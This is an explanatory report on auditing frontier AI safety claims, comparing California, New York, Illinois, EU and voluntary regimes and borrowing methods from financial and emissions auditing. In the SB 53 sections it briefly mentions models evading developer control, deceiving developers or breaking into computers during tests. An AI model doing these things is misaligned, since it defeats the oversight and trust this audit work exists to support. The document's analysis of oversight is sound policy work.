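# Tiered reporting standards for AI safety claims and how to make them auditable

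## What are the tiers in AI reporting, and what makes a report auditable?

In AI safety reporting, companies that build advanced AI models publish what the models can do, what harm they could cause and what the companies do to prevent it. Most of this reporting comes from frontier AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. In the paper, a developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, which excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model.

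Developers find out what a model can do by running evaluations. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a property of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. It is often a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The developer publishes some of the results in a system card (also called a model card or model report), the public report it issues with a model. System cards contain claims, which are statements that can be true or false. Some of the most important claims concern a danger threshold, the level of a risky ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back the model.

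In a hypothetical example, a developer sets its danger threshold for cyberattacks at success on 20% of a fixed set of 200 tasks. In the system card for its model, Model M, the developer writes, "Model M succeeds on fewer than 20% of these 200 cyberattack tasks". It concludes that Model M is below the threshold and releases it.

Customers, insurers, investors and regulators have little besides such statements to go on. They can try the released product, but they seldom learn the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or omitted a bad result. The company also has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Some of the secrecy is defensible, since details of how to misuse a model could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more over time, partly because developers may use some dangerous systems only in-house. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility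 Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, describes an "evidential inversion". Researchers can rerun an ordinary image-recognition benchmark because the code and test set are public, but a claim that outside testers found no dangerous help with biological weapons typically reaches the reader as prose, without a protocol.

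### Four meanings of "tier"

People who want to grade AI reporting use the word "tier" for at least four different things.

A tier can be a threshold that decides who must report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses thresholds for computing power and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

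There is some disagreement about what thresholds should measure. Brundage and colleagues prefer ability because it is closer to the risk, but they concede that computing power and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Computing power has also become a less reliable measure. Early rules counted the computing used in pre-training, the first long phase of training. Since then, reinforcement learning (later training by trial and reward) has grown in importance, and so has the computing a model uses while it answers. SB 53 counts the computing used for reinforcement learning but not for answering. Ability thresholds can miss risks too, since a model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general benchmarks. Vishwarupe and colleagues try to close such gaps with a second trigger. Their rules also cover any paper that reports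 a test of an ability such as autonomous cyberattack, however little computing the model took.

"Tier" can also refer to what a report describes, which may be a model, a deployed system or a whole company. The system includes the filters, tools, instructions and monitoring around the model. The company includes everything else it runs, its security and how it makes decisions. SB 53 covers more than one of these tiers, because it requires a large developer to publish both a transparency report for each new model and a framework for how it handles catastrophic risk in general.

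Confusing these levels leads to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where someone takes a sound finding about one part as a finding about the whole. They describe four ways this happens:

- Auditors examine the flagship product while an internal tool with broader permissions goes unexamined.
- The developer relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the tested system is no longer the one in use.
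- Components that are safe separately combine into something unsafe. (The reverse is possible too, as strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities low-risk.)
- The public interface is secure but the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

The third meaning of "tier" is who may read the information, and "disclosure tier" is a clearer name for it. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its transparency report on its website, while a large developer confidentially sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose public,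 controlled and restricted tiers, and would give a claim less weight if no outsider can review its evidence, even in confidence.

Finally, a tier can be an assurance level, which is how deeply someone checked the claim and so how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. SB 53 sets no minimum depth for checking a transparency report. In AGORA's copy of the Act, a large developer must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it seems that a developer that used none could meet this duty by saying so.

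One report has a position on all four scales, and the positions need not match. The invented system card for Model M might look like this:

| Meaning of "tier" | Position of the invented Model M report |
|---|---|
| Who must report | Top group: the developer exceeds both the computing and the revenue threshold |
| What the report describes | The model only; nothing on the deployed system or the company |
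| Who may read it | The score is public, the 200 tasks and the test records are confidential |
| How deeply someone checked it | No outside check |

A reader who heard that this was a "top-tier" report could easily take the first row for the last.

### Verification, audit, attestation and certification

The four words for checking need the same care, because each allows a different conclusion. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines them all.

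Verification uses objective evidence to confirm that a claim about past events or existing results is true. For example, an auditor of the invented developer might verify that Model M solved 31 of the 200 tasks. ISO/IEC use a separate term, validation, for claims about future use, and it confirms only that the claim is plausible. An auditor can therefore verify a test score but can at most validate a forecast such as "this model will not cause serious harm after release."

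An audit determines how far something meets requirements that were set before the audit started. Its conclusion can be partial, for instance that the developer followed most of its testing policy but skipped a step. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" more narrowly, for audits in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information both verifies the company's claims and evaluates its practices against relevant standards. They require the evaluation because a company can choose to claim very little. For example, verifying the claim "We thought about safety before deploying this system" would be almost worthless, even if the claim is true.

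An attestation is a formal statement that the requirements have been shown to be met. ISO/IEC call it a declaration when a company issues it about its own product. A company that announces in a system card that Model M is below the danger threshold comes close to making one. Certification is an attestation by a third party. A certificate is therefore a positive finding within a stated scope, but not by itself a legal guarantee.

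Accountants use "attestation" differently. *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's general standard for checking things other than past accounts, distinguishes two kinds of engagement. In an "attestation engagement", someone other than the auditor does the measuring, and the auditor concludes whether the resulting information is free of material misstatement, meaning errors big enough to change a reader's decision. In a "direct engagement", the auditor does the measuring. For Model M, the auditor would go through the developer's test records in an attestation engagement and run the 200 tasks again in a direct engagement.

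"Third party" also has a strict meaning. ISO/IEC defines it as someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A consultant who performs an internal audit under the company's control counts as a first party, and a regulator acting for consumers counts as a second party.

### Five conditions for an auditable report

An auditor working under the IAASB standard must confirm that certain preconditions hold before accepting a job. These preconditions and the standard's rules on who may do the work suggest five conditions for an AI safety report: a claim precise enough to be false, agreed criteria, retained evidence, access to that evidence, and a competent and independent checker. The sentence "our model is safe" and the invented claim about Model M differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

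An auditable claim must first be precise. Its subject must be identifiable, and different people must be able to measure that subject consistently. "Our model is safe" doesn't specify a model version, a kind of harm or a setting, so a developer could keep asserting it after almost any test result. The Model M claim, by contrast, is false if the model solves 40 or more tasks. A lighter check would not make the vague claim auditable, because the IAASB holds that a subject unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance.

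Criteria are the written rules against which an auditor judges a claim. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's users. Criteria are reliable if different auditors applying them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, so "safe" on its own is not a suitable criterion.

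The Model M sentence also leaves "succeeds" undefined. Suppose Model M has a 5% chance of solving any given task on a single attempt, and attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it would solve about 10 of the 200. With ten attempts per task, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so it would solve about 80. The same model passes under one rule and fails badly under the other. The developer therefore has to state the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the definition of success, preferably before running the test. A company may write these criteria itself, but under the IAASB standard they are unsuitable if the result would mislead the intended users.

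The developer must then have kept the evidence. For Model M, this would include the tasks, the exact version tested, a record of every attempt and the scoring of each one. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a similar list for claims about how often a model refuses harmful requests: the prompts, the judging protocol, the version identifier and the scoring rubric. Evidence can be lost for ordinary reasons. IAASB mentions document retention policies, inadequate information systems and auditors appointed at the wrong time. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers text that a developer redacts from its published documents, but not the test records behind them.

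The auditor also needs access, because a company can keep perfect records and refuse to show them. The IAASB suggests that the auditor seek the company's agreement to provide all the relevant information it knows of, anything further the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to the staff who hold evidence. If the company proposes limits so tight that the auditor expects to reach no conclusion, the auditor must turn the job down unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. This access doesn't require the company to publish the 200 tasks, since the auditor can read them in confidence.

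The last condition concerns the checker. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a short guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, describes three separate parties to any such engagement: the practitioner who checks, the party responsible for the information, and the users who will rely on the report. The practitioner needs auditing skill and enough knowledge of the subject, though IAASB allows outside experts to supply some of that knowledge. For Model M, someone on the team has to be able to tell a failed attack from a broken test environment. The practitioner can also lack independence without having a financial stake. The accountants' ethical code lists self-review as a threat, and a firm would face it if it had helped the developer write the 200 tasks.

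An auditor may still be able to examine part of the claim "Our model is safe." Where suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, IAASB lets the auditor examine that aspect alone, though the auditor may then need to make clear that the report does not cover the whole subject. The Model M claim covers one such aspect of safety. A company could pick the aspect on which it does well, so the auditor may need to consider whether it has left out more important areas with worse results. For example, Model M might be poor at cyberattacks but good at helping someone make a pathogen.

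Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims, such as a percentage on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as "safe enough". An auditor who confirms that Model M solved 31 of 200 tasks has confirmed a descriptive claim. To justify releasing the model, the developer would need separate evidence that 20% on these tasks is a sensible cutoff.

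## What must AI developers report today, and who checks it?

Suppose the developer of the invented Model M is a large company that offers its model in the United States and Europe. In December 2026 it must comply with a California law and a European one, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply on 1 January 2027. It may also have made voluntary commitments to a government or an international organisation. All of these laws and commitments lead to some kind of report or check, but they differ in how much the developer must write down, who reads it, and whether anyone outside the company must verify it.

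### California and New York

The other two state laws are modeled on California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The main document SB 53 requires is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer publicly describes how it handles catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of the Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

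The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses third parties and protects model weights. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

The Act lists the subjects a company must address but lets the company decide how to address them. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The developer of Model M could therefore choose the 200 tasks, the 20% cutoff and the number of attempts per task. Its transparency report would only need to summarise the assessment and the result, so a few sentences might be enough.

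No one outside the company has to verify that summary. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The state therefore has grounds to act against a false claim but no routine way to discover one. Shortly before Illinois's governor signed that state's law, the law firm Akerman said that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

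California nearly required annual third-party audits of whether developers comply with their own safety protocols, according to the committee's analysis of an earlier draft, also titled *SB 53*. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators later removed them to meet objections to the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and moved risk assessments of internal use out of the public documents. At the September 2025 hearing, the committee still listed two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents, and listed Anthropic as a supporter.

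SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Legislators narrowed this duty too, mostly to events that cause actual harm. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, the developer might not have to report it as long as nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but explicitly exempts academic institutions. Much of the two laws' text is identical. Both require the same items in a transparency report, and neither requires an outside audit.

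However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from SB 53 in several ways that matter for checking. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

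New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers pay for the office, which can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. This may be the most important difference, because the Act doesn't specify what a summary of a cyberattack test must contain, and New York could now do so without passing another law.

### Illinois adds an audit

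Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state law to require independent third-party audits of frontier AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit and the publication of a framework, start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

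The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's reporting duties, but also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make reports from different companies easier to compare. It would not add any information, since a machine-readable summary can be as short as any other.

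Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

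The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no copies. The auditor then writes a report that describes:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's framework and transparency duties
- any material deviations, with the developer's reasons and the auditor's recommendations
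- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real responsibility for them
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest

The developer must publish a redacted copy of this report and a summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public results could come well after January 2028.

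This is a much stronger check than anything in California or New York, and it meets several of the conditions for an auditable report, such as access to evidence and an independent checker. Its weak point is the criteria. The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but such standards cover how an auditor should work and don't define a good test of cyberattack ability. The Act also doesn't define "substantially" or "material", or specify whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance.

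For Model M, an Illinois auditor would have to confirm that the developer published its summaries and ran the assessments its framework describes. The auditor might also look into the score, because the audit covers the ban on materially false statements. But the Act does not require the auditor to sample the test records or repeat the test. A vague framework also makes the audit easier to pass. If the company writes only that it "evaluates cyber capabilities before release", almost any evaluation would comply.

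The audit does not cover incident reporting, since the Act deals with it in a separate section. An auditor could therefore find that a developer met every audited requirement even if the developer had failed to report a serious incident to the state.

### The European Union asks for more detail

In the European Union, developers report more detail to a regulator and less to the public. The AI Act (2024) covers providers of general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

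The Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, spells them out. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

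The code includes a Model Documentation Form, the closest thing in these rules to a standard template. It has separate fields for details including the model's architecture, size, training data, computing use and energy consumption. Each field is marked with who may receive the information: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. The AI Office and national authorities get their information only on request.

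A completed form would be fairly easy to check, because most of the entries are facts or quantities. But the entries mainly describe how a developer built and distributes a model. The form for Model M would include the computing power used in training but not the result on the 200 cyberattack tasks.

That result belongs in another document, the Safety and Security Model Report, which developers write for each model with systemic risk and send to the AI Office when they put the model on the market. The developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. None of the American laws requires a developer to give a regulator raw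 test material.

Five samples help explain a test but are a weak check on its score. Suppose Model M's developer reports 31 successes in 200 tasks, with one attempt per task, but has wrongly marked another 20 successes as failures. The true score is 51, or 25.5%, which is above the 20% threshold. The chance that five randomly chosen attempts include none of the 20 errors is about 59%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem, or a policy of always asking.

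The code also requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is sufficiently similar to one already known to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office. However, no independent auditor has to judge whether the developer's own report is accurate and complete.

The AI Office has to do the checking itself. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, the duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

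Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules for assessment and disclosure, and treats independent verification as Illinois's innovation. That is right about audits, but the grouping understates the difference between publishing a summary and sending a regulator a long report with test samples attached.

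### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The two-page accord creates no new legal requirements.

Each company commits to four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the terms quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Fourth, an independent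 committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House announced some in early December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

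The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is a little odd. The auditors can wait for the standards, or help the companies see where their controls are unclear. But if the auditors help write the standards, they will later be checking their own work.

The accord also lets each company decide what its controls are for, so an auditor can confirm that a control is "operating as intended" by the company without judging whether that intention is adequate. Suppose the developer of Model M has a control that blocks release if the model solves 40 or more of the 200 tasks. An auditor could confirm that this control works perfectly even if the tasks were so hard that a dangerous model would solve fewer than 40.

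It is also unclear how much the auditors will do. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds broader and more continuous than the accord's assessment of controls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal.

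### The Hiroshima Process and AI Verify

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a voluntary reporting framework for it. Companies answer a questionnaire on seven areas, including how they evaluate risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

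Most of the questionnaire's questions are open-ended, so a small firm and a frontier developer can both use it, but two companies can answer the same question at very different levels of detail. The answers describe general practices more than particular models, so a reader might learn that Model M's developer tests for cyberattack ability without learning what the model scored. No outside auditor has to verify the answers.

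Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework with software, in 2022. A company runs technical tests on its own system, for instance of fairness and robustness, and completes a checklist of its processes under 11 governance principles. The software then produces a report. Standard tests help an auditor, who can rerun them and compare the results. But the company can do all the testing itself, there is no pass mark, and the original software was made for simpler systems, such as image classifiers. Singapore added a separate toolkit for language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024.

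### The case for voluntary and flexible reporting

Supporters of the White House accord say the companies are already acting responsibly. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said safety and innovation do not conflict, since companies are developing technology for both. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it would not be the only thing the companies ever did.

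Speed is a point in its favour. Companies that signed in September agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. Illinois's audit duty begins about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and California's dropped proposal would have taken more than four years. Flexibility also helps, because tests in this field go out of date quickly. If a law had named the 200 tasks in the Model M example, developers might have to keep running them long after every new model could solve them all.

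SB 53 combines some of this flexibility with legal force, since the company writes the framework but then has to follow it. The accord has no such backing. Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the commitments only "morally binding". The legislatures of California and New York both acknowledged that major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but found that not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information, and gave this as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

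### The proposed federal law

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July 2026, would set national reporting and audit requirements for AI developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) explains that it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws.

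CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would cover, supports it. The bill's prospects still looked poor in the autumn. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of that month, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

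A federal law could replace much of Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit leaves out.

### Audits without criteria, and detail without audits

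The table compares the rules in force or agreed by December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | How much detail | Who receives it | Outside check | Criteria for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Summaries; the developer chooses the methods | The public; the state for internal use and incidents | None required | None; developers must follow their own frameworks |
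| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same thresholds | Framework "in detail", summaries of assessments | The public; a state office for internal use and incidents | None required | None; the office may add reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Same thresholds | Machine-readable summaries | The public and the state | Annual independent audit | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework |
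| EU AI Act and code | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for systemic risk | Itemised form; safety report with test samples | Mainly the AI Office | Outside evaluators test the model; no audit of the report | The Act and the code, applied by the AI Office |
| White House accord | Six companies | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | External auditor or evaluator | The company's own controls |
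| Hiroshima Process | Volunteers | Open-ended questionnaire | The public | None required | None |
| AI Verify | Volunteers | Test results and a process checklist | The company decides | None required | 11 principles, no pass mark |

Illinois and the White House accord both provide for an independent auditor, but the auditor has to work largely from standards the company wrote for itself. The EU has the most detailed documents but leaves their verification to a regulator rather than an independent auditor.

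A developer that operates in both the EU and Illinois could have its Illinois auditor check its compliance with parts of the EU code. SB 315 requires the developer's framework to describe how it incorporates international standards and industry best practice, and requires the developer to comply with that framework. If Model M's developer wrote the EU code's rules on evaluations and test samples into its Illinois framework, the auditor would have to check whether it followed them. No law requires the developer to do this, and doing so would give the auditor more ways to find fault.

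## How did company accounts and emissions reports become auditable?

Auditors check company accounts and industrial emissions reports against detailed criteria that neither they nor the company wrote. Illinois's auditors will largely lack such criteria. The United States began to require audited accounts from listed companies after the stock market crash of 1929, and standard-setters have been adding to the accounting rules ever since. In 2005 the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) began to require power stations and factories to give up one tradable allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A plant could save money by understating its emissions, so governments needed figures that someone could check.

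### Splitting a balance sheet into assertions

A balance sheet is too large a claim to check all at once, so auditors split it into assertions, the smaller claims a company makes, often implicitly, whenever it publishes a figure. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, sorts these assertions into categories. For example, a company that reports $60 million of goods in its warehouses is asserting that the goods exist, that it owns them, that the figure includes everything it should (completeness), and that it has valued and described the goods correctly.

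Each assertion needs its own test. To check existence, the auditor picks items from the company's records and looks for them in the warehouse. To check completeness, the auditor picks items in the warehouse and looks for them in the records, because an auditor who worked only from the records would never find an item the company had left out of them. To check valuation, the auditor compares the recorded values with purchase invoices and recent selling prices.

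The hypothetical claim that Model M solved 31 of 200 tasks can be divided in the same way. The developer is asserting that the attempts happened and used the version it released, that the records include every attempt, even from runs it discarded, and that it marked each attempt correctly.

Completeness is probably the hardest of these to check. Companies tend to overstate what they own and understate what they owe, so auditors worry most about whether assets exist and whether the list of debts is complete. A dangerous ability is more like a debt than an asset, because the developer would prefer it to be small. Auditors find unrecorded debts by looking outside the list, for example at payments the company made just after year-end. Similarly, an auditor of an AI developer could start from the developer's computing logs and look for test runs missing from the report.

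### Materiality decides how much to test

An error is material if it could change a reader's decision. For a profitable company, auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, then set a lower one for individual tests because small errors add up.

The amount of error an auditor can tolerate largely determines the sample size. Suppose an auditor picks dollars at random from $60 million of unpaid customer invoices and checks the invoice that each dollar belongs to. If 5% of the money is wrong, the chance that 60 picks all miss the errors is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Halving the tolerable error from 5% to 2.5% roughly doubles the sample needed for the same confidence, to about 120 picks.

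For Model M, the main question is whether the true score is below 40, so the distance to that threshold is a sensible measure of materiality. The reported score is 31, so nine successes wrongly marked as failures would make the claim false. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine, the auditor would need to re-mark 47 of the 169 recorded failures. If the reported score were 38, two such errors would be enough to make the claim false, and the auditor would need to re-mark 126 of the 162 failures. A developer whose score is just below the threshold should therefore expect a much more extensive audit.

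### Limited and reasonable assurance

The amount of testing also depends on the assurance level. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) is a guide from Kenya's accountancy institute to the new international standard for checking sustainability reports. It describes limited assurance as involving fewer procedures than reasonable assurance and leading to a negatively worded conclusion rather than a positively worded one.

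For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions, compares figures and looks further where something seems wrong. Reasonable assurance also involves much more direct testing, such as tracing figures back to source documents. For example, notes published by XRB, New Zealand's accounting standard-setter, explain that only for reasonable assurance does the new standard require the auditor to consider direct tests of every disclosure they judge material, even if the risk of error seems low.

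For Model M, a limited assurance conclusion might read, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the score is materially misstated." A reasonable assurance conclusion would begin with "In our opinion", as in an example XRB reproduces from the general assurance standard, and state that the score is correct in all material respects. A reader who doesn't know these conventions could easily miss the difference, or even think the limited version sounds stronger.

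The amount of work an auditor does also varies a lot between limited-assurance engagements. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) therefore includes a section summarising that work in limited-assurance reports. The IAASB gives only an outline of the section, because ready-made wording would become boilerplate. AI audit reports would need such a summary at either level of assurance, since nobody yet knows what a normal AI audit involves.

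An auditor can't confirm a forecast at either level. According to XRB, the new standard's model report states that the auditor does not assure the outcome of forward-looking information.

### Internal controls and machine-readable tags

An auditor sees only a small sample of a company's transactions, usually months later, so the auditor depends on the company's own routines for catching errors. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting. Larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on those controls. Other countries have similar rules. For instance, the Financial Reporting Council of Nigeria (2024) can require independent attestation of management's assessment.

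Testing a control often means testing the data behind it. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US group that represents audit firms, explains that if a control uses a computer-generated report, the auditor must also test whether that report is accurate and complete. Suppose a committee at Model M's developer has to see the cyberattack score before any release. The auditor can confirm from the minutes that the committee saw a score, but the control is worthless if that score came from an older version of the model or left out some runs.

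Control reports are expensive. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) used the size threshold in the US rules to compare small companies that had to comply with similar ones that did not. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative but on balance reduced the companies' market value. Frontier developers are much larger, so the cost would probably matter less to them.

Accounts also became easier to compare. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to require companies to file their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), starting with the largest. In XBRL, each figure carries a tag that identifies what it measures, the period and the unit, so software can collect the same item from thousands of companies. *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) found that companies published more figures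 in their footnotes once they had to tag the footnotes in detail.

The tags depend on a shared dictionary of accounting terms, and tagging a figure doesn't make it accurate. Illinois's machine-readable summaries will need a shared dictionary too. Without one, a "success rate" might be based on one attempt per task at one developer and ten at another.

### Monitoring tiers in the EU's carbon market

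Unlike accounting, the EU ETS limits how uncertain a measurement may be. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets four tiers for measuring the amount of fuel a plant burns. Over the whole reporting period, the maximum uncertainty is ±7.5% in Tier 1, ±5% in Tier 2, ±2.5% in Tier 3 and ±1.5% in Tier 4.

Larger plants have to measure more precisely. Under the current version of the rules (EUR-Lex, 2025), category A plants emit up to 50,000 tonnes a year, category B plants up to 500,000 tonnes, and category C plants more. Category A plants need at least Tier 2 for gas and liquid fuels and Tier 1 for solid fuels such as coal. Category B and C plants must normally use the highest tier for their main fuels. They can use a lower tier if they show the authority that the required one is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive, but improvements costing up to €4,000 per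 reporting period never count as unreasonably expensive for plants of this size.

Take an invented power plant that burns 100,000 tonnes of natural gas a year. Its operator multiplies the amount of fuel by its energy content and then by the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. The standard values for natural gas are 48.0 terajoules per thousand tonnes and 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. A plant of this size would normally have to analyse its gas at least weekly instead of relying on standard values, but suppose the results are the same. The plant then emits:

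100 × 48.0 × 56.1 = 269,280 tonnes

This puts it in category B, assuming its past emissions were similar, so its gas meter must meet Tier 4. The table shows how each tier affects its emissions figure, counting only the uncertainty in the amount of fuel.

| Tier | Maximum uncertainty | Effect on the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±20,200 tonnes |
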